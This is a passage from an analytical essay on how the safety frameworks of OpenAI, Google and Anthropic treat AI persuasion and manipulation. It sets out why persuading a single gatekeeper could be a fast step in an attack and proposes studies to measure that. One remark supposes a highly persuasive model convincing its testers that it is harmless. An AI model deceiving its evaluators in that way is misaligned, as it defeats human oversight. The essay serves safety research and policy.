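Most of the criticism in Fortune concerned persuasion as a harm in itself. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who was more descriptive than critical, thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or fold it into its existing rules. He called AI's persuasive power in politics "still a contested issue". Goldman and Kahn quote none of them on the case of an attacker who needs to persuade one particular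 person.

Mowshowitz could find only one technical reason for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which he traces to Meta. He accepts that there is good reason to leave out a harm if society can deal with it after it starts. But he objects that people who have come to believe something may not want to undo the results, and may stop others from undoing them.

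The experiments so far give this only limited support, because most of the AI's effect on opinions disappeared within ten months. The objection would be much stronger if a model had the power described in the old top rating, since such a model could presumably also persuade its testers that it was harmless. But lasting belief hardly matters for a single step in an attack, because a guard only has to be persuaded for long enough to open the gate.

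### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google made the opposite choice five months after OpenAI. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen during interactions with the model and be reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google kept the threshold in version 3.1 of the framework, in April 2026, but labelled it exploratory and warned that it might change substantially.

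If a model reaches Google's threshold for manipulation, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it to outside users. Google therefore assumes that manipulation could cause severe harm and that tests before release can give warning of it. Its tests of Gemini 3 Pro found no sign of greater success at manipulation, but they may have been too small to detect it.

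The threshold's wording suits a model that influences many people in conversation, but it fits two kinds of plot less well. A model that recruited one person in 100,000 would hardly be changing behaviour systematically, even if it held enough conversations to find 100 recruits. And if a plotter used a model to rehearse a telephone call to a guard, the guard would never interact with the model.

In the same update, Google added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. It set them for weapons and for AI systems that might escape human control, but not for manipulation.

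Google also recommends how well a company should protect a model from theft at each threshold. For manipulation, it argues that the "lower velocity" of the harm and the possibility of social defences count against costly security measures. It still recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for weapons and cyber attacks. Google therefore uses the argument about speed to oppose security above that level, but not to exclude manipulation from the framework.

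### The EU Code and OpenAI's later documents

European regulation has since led OpenAI to list manipulation as a danger again. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament objected to a draft of the code that made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

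OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, to meet the EU code and a Californian law. The framework describes harmful manipulation mainly as influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion. OpenAI sets three capability tiers each for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

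That makes sense for an influence operation, which needs many messages over a long period and gives a company time to notice. It makes less sense for an approach to one gatekeeper, which may involve a few messages and end before anyone looks at them. If a model talked a guard into opening a gate and 60 people died, the deaths would exceed the document's threshold of 50, but OpenAI's main precaution against manipulation would probably come too late.

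When it published the governance framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached its critical level for cyber attacks, and still linked to its April 2025 announcement. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said it was working on a framework to codify its practices for training runs, but did not say whether this was the promised rewrite. No new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by the end of November, so the 2025 exclusion of persuasion apparently still applies.

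OpenAI has revised the Model Spec, one of the places it moved persuasion to. Since 29 October the document has had five core values, including human agency. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new principles are meant to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes this as helping users make their own decisions, and reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the document.

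Protecting users' choices is a good defence against a chatbot that manipulates its user. In a plot, however, the user may be using the chatbot to manipulate somebody else, so the defence would depend on another of the five values, harm minimisation. OpenAI's training seems to have improved in this respect. In tests by Kowal and colleagues, GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released after dropping persuasion from the framework, attempted harmful persuasion far less often than GPT-4o.

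Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers a model that replaces a scarce specialist, but not one that persuades that specialist to join the plot, which could solve the same problem for the attacker. Anthropic addresses at least part of the danger by training Claude not to help with illegitimate seizures of power.

### How quickly the harm arrives

It is reasonable to describe most changes in public opinion as slow and reversible. Opponents can answer a false claim, platforms can close accounts, and many people drift back to their earlier views. But when persuasion is one step in an attack, there is only time to respond until the remaining steps are complete. After an organiser persuades a biologist to start a weapons programme, months or years of work may follow, and police have that long to discover it. If an attacker is already outside the gate and only needs to persuade the guard, the harm may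 follow within minutes.

The argument about speed therefore holds for recruits who join early but is weak for gatekeepers whom the attacker approaches last. Social defences have a similar limit, because people can publicly rebut propaganda that everybody hears but not a private conversation they don't know about.

Even large groups can be persuaded quickly when the other requirements are already in place, as in the coups Singh studied. In Rwanda the propaganda built up over months, but most of the victims died in about the first six weeks of killing.

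Read literally, OpenAI's criterion excludes slow changes in opinion but not a slow deception that ends in a sudden attack. The criterion is whether people feel the harm immediately "once realized", meaning once the outcome has occurred, and it sets no limit on how long the preparations may take. OpenAI tracks biological capabilities even though a biological attack could also take months to prepare.

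### Whether safeguards on the other steps are enough

OpenAI could reply that it doesn't need a separate category for persuasion, because it already guards the steps that make an attack catastrophic. In the four-step chain, better persuasion raised the probability of a successful attack from 0.0005 to 0.00075. If safeguards on AI models cut the probability of the technique step from 0.05 to 0.005, the same improvement in persuasion would raise the probability of a successful attack from 0.00005 to 0.000075. Better persuasion would still increase the risk by half, but the added risk would be a tenth as large.

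The existing categories may already include some persuasion. A model reaches OpenAI's high level for cyber attacks if, for example, it can automate an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target. If such an operation required deceiving an employee, the model would have to do that too. OpenAI's biological tests include less persuasion. They cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of a biological agent, but recruitment is not one of them, and OpenAI's examples concern information, laboratory problems and the use of tools such as online ordering.

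The reply works only when attackers depend on AI for the technical steps. Rwanda's militias, the officers in the coups Singh studied and whoever sent the anthrax letters already had the weapons or skill they needed. A filter on biological or cyber requests would not affect people like these. If they used AI to recruit or deceive others, persuasion might be all that AI contributed.

Persuasion could also weaken safeguards. OpenAI describes one that gives dangerous capabilities only to people it trusts not to misuse them. The person or automated check that decides whom to trust becomes a gatekeeper, and applicants have a reason to lie. In all five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed, the users tried to hide who they were. If better deception also doubled the probability of the technique step in the example, from 0.005 to 0.01, the probability of a successful attack would rise from 0.00005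 to 0.00015. It would triple instead of rising by half, because persuasion would help the attacker get past a technical safeguard as well as find accomplices.

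## What evidence could settle manipulation's marginal contribution

Nobody has measured how much better persuasion would raise the probability of a catastrophic attack, and counting catastrophes would be far too slow a way to find out. Suppose that attacks that kill thousands happen once a decade on average, and that persuasive AI doubles the rate to two a decade. Over 90 years an observer would expect 9 attacks at the old rate and 18 at the new one, and might decide to conclude that the rate had doubled after seeing 15 or more. At the old rate, chance alone would produce that many about 4 per cent of the time. At the doubled rate, the observer would see that many about 79 per cent of the time. A standard approximation, for 5 per cent false alarms and an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real doubling, gives the same period:

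T ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (2 × (√0.2 − √0.1)))² ≈ 90 years

The 0.1 and 0.2 are attacks per year, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the observer knows the old rate exactly. If the observer had to estimate it from an equally long period before the change, each period would need to last about 180 years. If AI raised the rate by a fifth instead of doubling it, noticing the change would take about 1,700 years even with the old rate known. A rise also would not show that persuasion had caused it, since technology and politics would have changed too.

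How soon a doubling in the rate of attacks can be noticed depends on the number of events more than the number of years. It takes a period in which the old rate would have produced about nine events, and less severe attacks reach that number much sooner. For example, DW reports that researchers counted 110 acts of sabotage and attempted attacks in Europe between January 2022 and July 2025 that they attributed to Russia, or about 31 a year. At that rate, a doubling would be noticeable in less than four months. But an arson attack by a paid petty criminal is very different from a massacre, so this kind of evidence is hard to apply to catastrophes even though it can be collected quickly.

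### Four tests from growth economics

Growth economists have a similar difficulty because they can't rerun a country's history with one policy changed. In their 2008 guide, Hausmann and colleagues proposed looking for signs that an input is scarce. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, restate these signs as four questions about a shortage of skilled workers. Is the price of skill high? Would investment and growth rise with the supply of skilled workers? Are firms trying to work around the shortage? Are firms that rely most on skill less common than firms that need little?

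The application to persuasion below is this reference's own, and nobody has tested it.

| Sign that an input is binding | What to observe in the case of persuasion |
|---|---|
| Its price is high | What attackers pay insiders, and the people who recruit insiders |
| Easing the shortage changes the outcome | Whether attacks increase when a persuasive medium arrives |
| People spend effort getting round it | What attackers invest in avoiding accomplices |
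| Those who need little of it thrive | Whether successful plots are smaller than attempted ones |

The answers are useful only when compared with those for other inputs. Santos and Hani stress that skill is the binding constraint only if it is scarcer than whatever else firms need. Similarly, a high price for insiders would be informative only when compared with the price of getting into the same system or building by technical means.

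### What attackers pay insiders

Insiders seem fairly cheap to recruit. @IT's *サイバー犯罪者は企業の従業員をいくらで「闇堕ち」させるのか* (2026), a Japanese report on research by the security company Check Point, gives the usual payment for one-off access or information as $3,000 to $15,000. The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft* describes a software company employee who reportedly sold his login for about $2,700. That was less than 0.003 per cent of the more than $100 million the thieves took. If willing insiders had been scarce, he could have asked for far more, provided he knew what his login was worth.

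Violence can be cheap too. RUSI's *£10 for graffiti & £7,000 for MURDER* (2026) quotes Kinga Redlowska, who co-wrote a report on Russian sabotage, as saying that recruiters have "almost a pricing menu". *Russia’s low-level agents*, a study of 145 such recruits, calls them "cheap and plentiful". At the prices in RUSI's headline, murder costs 700 times as much as graffiti, but £7,000 is still a small sum for a government.

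These prices come from people who made or accepted offers, so they leave out everyone who refused. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware gangs focus on winning hearts and minds* reports that a gang offered a BBC correspondent 15 per cent of a future ransom for access to his computer. When he refused, the gang raised its offer to 0.25 per cent of the BBC's revenues and promised that he would never have to work again. A proper price study would record how many people recruiters approached at each price and how many accepted.

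There is no visible market for mass killing. Santos and Hani warn that an observed price can be meaningless when something distorts the market, as when banks ration credit instead of charging more for it. An economist then has to estimate a shadow price, which is what one more unit of the input would be worth to the buyer. The shadow price of a willing accomplice might be enormous for a group that wants to kill thousands, but a group that never advertises leaves no data for estimating it, and people who would never do it for money have no price.

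Some people with rare access also cooperate without pay. According to FAS, a US Defense Department study found that two thirds of American spies since 1990 had volunteered and that 80 per cent received no payment. In these cases, a low price means only that the few willing people had their own reasons, not that willing people were common.

The recruiter's fee is probably the most useful price to measure. ITPro's *'The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore'* (2026) describes a market for insiders with brokers and referral bonuses. If persuasive skill is scarce, brokers should earn a large share of what attackers spend on an insider, and that share should fall as AI gets better at the brokers' job. If trust is the scarce input, attackers should spend heavily on guarantees. Help Net Security's *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (2026) gives some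 sign of this in its report on 85 records of insider crime collected by the security company Intel 471. Some of the criminals used or proposed escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have delivered, or paid in stages. A more persuasive recruiter wouldn't obviously remove the need for these guarantees.

### What follows when a persuasive medium arrives

In 2006 and 2007, for example, Panama eased a skills shortage by relaxing its limits on foreign workers for companies that set up headquarters there or moved into a new industrial zone. Rapid growth followed, which Santos and Hani take as a sign that a lack of skills might have been the main constraint. But by 2010 employers were paying foreigners 47 per cent more than comparable Panamanians, so skilled people were apparently scarce again.

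The equivalent for persuasion would be a rise in attacks, or in the number of people joining them, after a new medium reaches an area. The Rwandan radio study and the study of broadcasts urging fighters to defect both come close to this. Panama is also a reason to keep measuring after the first change. A persuasive medium's first effect could be larger than its lasting effect, because a group that suddenly found plenty of recruits might then run short of weapons or of people it trusted.

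### Whether attackers try to avoid accomplices

Attackers short of accomplices might divide jobs into innocent-looking parts, force people to help, or pay for software that does an accomplice's work, much as firms short of skilled workers train their own or hire abroad. Researchers would need to measure how much attackers spend on these workarounds compared with what they spend on getting past technical obstacles.

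Recent evidence from cybercrime mostly points the other way. Computer Weekly reports that the security company NCC sees gangs recruiting insiders partly to rely less on software flaws, which the owner could fix at any time. These gangs use people to get round a technical shortage. Russia's intelligence services, by contrast, recruited people to replace other people. The Moscow Times (2026) reports officials' account that the services turned to criminals, migrants and the unemployed after European countries expelled hundreds of intelligence officers. The expulsions seem to have caused a shortage of trained officers, but not of people willing to start a fire for a small payment.

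An attacker might also avoid accomplices for fear that they would talk. One way to distinguish this fear from a shortage of willing people is to look at how a group treats volunteers. A group that can't persuade enough people to join should accept almost any suitable volunteer, whereas a group that fears its recruits would talk should turn suitable volunteers away.

Even in economics, the effort spent on overcoming a constraint can be a misleading sign, on its own, of how much that constraint binds. More firms offered formal training in Ecuador than in Chile, but 22 per cent of firms in Chile, an unusually large share, named poorly educated workers as their biggest obstacle. Ecuador's share was the lowest among the Latin American countries compared.

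### Whether small plots do better

Santos and Hani call the remaining test "camels and hippos". Camels thrive in a desert and hippos are absent, which suggests that the desert lacks water. Similarly, if a shortage of willing people limits attackers, plots that need few of them should be common among the successes.

Small successful plots have to be compared with all attempts, because most attempts may have been small to begin with. Even then, secrecy can produce the same excess of small plots as a shortage of recruits would. If 100 plots have five members each and another 100 have twenty, then at the earlier risk of 5 per cent per member, about 77 of the small plots and 36 of the large ones stay secret. Small plots make up half of the attempts but 68 per cent of those that stay secret, even though every group found all the recruits it wanted.

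A comparison across places would be more informative. Santos and Hani adapt a method from Nunn (2007), who tested whether industries that depend on a particular input do relatively worse in countries that lack it. In South Africa, where apartheid had kept most people out of good schools, they found that skill-intensive industries contributed less to exports. A similar study of attacks could test whether plots that need many accomplices do relatively worse where sympathisers are few. The places should have similar police forces, so that differences in how hard it is to keep a plot secret don't distort the comparison.

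### How much four weak signs add up to

Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, explains that the logic behind the four tests is Bayesian. An analyst starts with a probability that some input is binding and adjusts it according to how often each sign appears when the input is binding and when it isn't. Suppose the starting probability that willing people are the binding constraint is 30 per cent. If successful plots would be unusually small 80 per cent of the time when people are binding, and 50 per cent of the time when they aren't, seeing small plots raises the probability to

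(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 41 per cent

Four independent signs of this strength would raise the probability to about 74 per cent. But the signs probably aren't independent. Fear of informers could explain high prices, a preference for working alone and the small size of successful plots, in which case the signs together would be little stronger as evidence than one alone.

Lippolis also reports Aghion and Durlauf's criticism that the method can't deal with an input when both supply and demand are lacking. This is a problem here because many violent groups may have no wish to commit a massacre and nobody willing to carry one out. MCC's *Constraints Analysis*, which sets out how an American aid agency uses the tests, makes the related point that a country may have few loans because lenders are short of money or because nobody wants to borrow. Researchers studying plots therefore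 have to establish that a group wanted mass casualties before asking what it lacked.

Critics also say the method focuses on today's constraint and misses those that appear later. Analysts would have to repeat the tests as AI lowers technical barriers.

### Recording where plots stop

The most direct study would record which step stopped each of a large number of failed and foiled plots. The researchers would publish their coding rules before opening the files, because when a plot had both an incompetent chemist and a nervous accomplice, they could easily pick either one afterwards as the reason it failed. Two people would code each case separately, without knowing which view the study was meant to test.

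Counting how many plots each step stopped would still give a misleading answer. Suppose 60 of 100 plots fail for lack of accomplices, and 30 of the remaining 40 fail at the technical step. Lack of accomplices stops twice as many plots as lack of skill, but 40 per cent of plots find accomplices, whereas only 25 per cent of those that reach the technical step get past it. Successes would rise from 10 to 25 if every plot found accomplices, and to 40 if every plot that reached the technical step got past it. The study therefore needs to record every step a plot passed as well as the one where it stopped.

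The main bias comes from plots that nobody detected. Suppose that 100 plots fail because somebody refuses to join and another 100 because the weapon doesn't work. Suppose also that police hear of 40 per cent of the refusals, because some people who refuse report the approach, but only 10 per cent of the technical failures. Police files will then contain 40 refusals and 10 technical failures, so a lack of willing recruits would seem to explain four fifths of the failures when it explains half. The files could instead understate refusals if people who refuse their friends usually say nothing.

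Researchers can estimate the missing cases by comparing two sources. If court files contain 60 plots, interviews with former members reveal 30, and 12 appear in both, the estimated total is

60 × 30 ÷ 12 = 150

The two sources together contain 78 different plots, so about 72 would be missing from both. This estimate is reliable only if appearing in one source doesn't make a plot more likely to appear in the other. Notorious plots tend to appear in both, which would make the estimate too low. The researchers would also need a separate estimate for each cause of failure, or the correction would leave the bias in place.

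Data for a first attempt already exist. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) added 41 incidents to the sabotage count mentioned earlier and identified more of the people behind attacks already on it. Such records keep changing as investigators learn more, and these revisions could be mistaken for changes in the attackers' behaviour.

The researchers would have to protect the people who talked to them and leave out any detail that could help somebody finish a failed plot. The results would apply well to attacks like those in the files, but there are very few plots aimed at thousands of deaths, and a group like Aum Shinrikyo might fail for different reasons than two brothers with a car.

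### A harmless task that needs skill and a stranger

An experiment could show how persuasion and technical help combine. Each team would have to build and program a harmless device, such as a weather sensor, and get a missing part from a stranger who would prefer to keep it. The researchers would randomly assign each team an AI that helps with persuasion, an AI that helps with technical work, both, or neither.

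The table gives invented success rates for three ways the experiment could turn out. The last column is the interaction, which is the success rate with both aids, minus the rates with each aid alone, plus the rate with neither.

| How the inputs combine | Neither | Persuasion aid | Technical aid | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps must succeed | 5% | 10% | 15% | 30% | +10 points |
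| Skill is the scarcest input at first | 5% | 5% | 15% | 30% | +15 points |
| Either route is enough | 5% | 10% | 15% | 19% | −1 point |

In the top row, the persuasion aid adds 5 points on its own but 15 points to teams that also have technical help. The two aids are complements, so each is worth more when a team has the other. In the middle row, persuasion adds nothing until technical help has removed the first shortage. Researchers who tested persuasion alone would wrongly conclude that it didn't matter. The bottom row shows what we would expect if the substitution argument is right. That result is possible only if the rules let a team finish without the stranger, for example by making the missing part itself.

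Interactions are hard to measure. Detecting the 10 points in the top row, with an 80 per cent chance of success and the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms, would take about 370 teams in each of four groups, or nearly 1,500 in all. The laboratory trial of AI help for novices had 153 participants.

Some criminals already divide the work along these lines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings* (2026) reports on files, leaked in October, that describe how the extortion group has one person calm the victim on the phone while another operates the victim's computer. If the files are genuine, neither person could do much without the other, which fits the top row.

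The experiment would overstate how easy persuasion is, mainly because a stranger risks almost nothing by handing over a weather sensor's missing part. The strangers must also have agreed to be in a study, which would make them more cooperative still. Building the device must not resemble a step in making a weapon. We could infer nothing about catastrophe from the success rates. The sign of the interaction depends on how the steps fit together, so it might carry over, but only to pathways with the same structure.

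### Natural experiments with access to AI

The radio studies compared places that received a signal with places where hills blocked it. Researchers could make a similar comparison for AI when a service reaches some countries or languages before others, has a long outage, or is banned by a government. They would compare how many people joined armed groups, left them, or reported an attempt to recruit them, with and without access to the service.

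A chatbot's arrival brings both technical help and persuasion, so if attacks increased, the comparison couldn't show which was responsible. Radio was a cleaner case because RTLM didn't teach its listeners how to make weapons. A better test would be possible if a company changed how often its model wrote harmful persuasion on request but left its filters on weapons and cyber attacks unchanged. Even then, some users would switch to another company's model, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

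Researchers could only observe such changes, because it would be indefensible to give an armed group a better recruiting tool to see what happened. Reading private conversations would also need strict limits. To detect a rise of a fifth, a study would need to cover a period in which about 170 events would have happened anyway. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so it would have to count enlistments or minor attacks. This design has come closest of all to studying catastrophe, because the Rwandan study measured participation in a genocide, though its result may not apply to a small group acting in secret.

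### Testing costly requests on employees

Companies already pay testers to try to deceive their staff. With a company's permission, researchers could use these tests to find out whether AI still helps the testers when employees have more to lose by agreeing to a request. Every request would be harmless, such as asking to borrow a badge that opens nothing, but some would seem to carry a real risk of a reprimand.

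Suppose a human caller gets 20 per cent of employees to hold a door, 10 per cent to lend a badge and 4 per cent to do something they think could bring a formal warning. If a caller with AI help gets 30, 13 and 4 per cent, the AI's advantage disappears as the risk to the employee rises. If the caller with AI help instead gets 30, 15 and 6 per cent, the AI multiplies success by 1.5 at every level, and there would be more reason to worry about requests that nobody can test. Reliably distinguishing 4 per cent from 6 per cent would take about 1,900 employees in each group, so a single company would rarely be large enough.

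The human callers would need proper preparation. Luna Moth reportedly gives its callers scripts with answers to common objections, and an AI that outperforms an unprepared researcher might not outperform those callers.

Companies that volunteer for tests probably train their staff better than most, which would make gatekeepers look harder to persuade than they are. The tests also raise an ethical problem even with the company's permission, because employees can't consent in advance without spoiling the test. At a minimum, researchers would have to tell them afterwards and make sure nobody was punished. Offering people real bribes to commit real crimes would be unacceptable.

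The results would apply fairly directly to a guard who opens a gate without knowing why somebody wants it open, because he too believes he is taking a small risk. They would apply much less to an accomplice who knows that people will die.

### Expert estimates of single steps

No experiment can test catastrophe directly, so that evidence has to come from expert judgement. The experts should estimate one step at a time instead of the whole risk. Former recruiters, negotiators and police officers would estimate the chance of finding an accomplice with and without persuasive AI, and scientists would do the same for the technical steps. The organisers would include some questions with known answers and give more weight to the experts who did well on them.

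Errors build up when an analyst multiplies the estimates for each step. If the estimates for five steps are all too high by a factor of two, the final probability is 32 times too high. If each is off by a factor of two but the errors are independent, the final probability is typically off by a factor of about five. The estimate of persuasion's proportional effect is less sensitive to these errors. If persuasion changes only the people step, the errors in the other steps cancel out when the analyst divides the probability with AI by the probability without it. Experts could therefore be very wrong about how hard a weapon is to make and still usefully estimate whether persuasion would raise the risk by a tenth or double it, though they would not know how many attacks that means.

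The experts' reliance on the same sources is a worse problem than the arithmetic. Most specialists have read about Aum and al-Qaeda, and if they all draw the same mistaken lesson, averaging their answers won't correct it. The organisers should withhold technical details that an expert doesn't need, and publish only the kind of each step and the range of estimates. Results from the other studies could gradually replace the guesses, starting with the step the experts disagree about most.

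### What each view predicts

All three views are consistent with the rarity of catastrophic attacks and with the fact that many successful attackers work alone. The table lists results on which the views differ.

| View | What it predicts | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Materials, skill and logistics are the bottleneck | Groups that want mass casualties usually find enough people, then fail at technical steps. Persuasion aid adds little unless a team also has technical aid. | Groups with working weapons and the skill to use them repeatedly give up because nobody will take part. |
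| Willing people, trust and coordination are scarcer | Capable groups fail because people refuse, inform or hold back. Plots that need many accomplices do relatively worse where sympathisers are few, even under similar policing. | Recruiters fill positions quickly and cheaply for acts that the recruits know will kill many people, or technical help alone brings a large rise in attacks. |
| Cooperation can be bought, forced or bypassed | When defenders close one route, attackers switch to another and succeed about as often. Persuasion aid adds little while payment or a technical route is available. | Attacks fall sharply when defenders make one group of gatekeepers harder to persuade, although the other routes stay open. |
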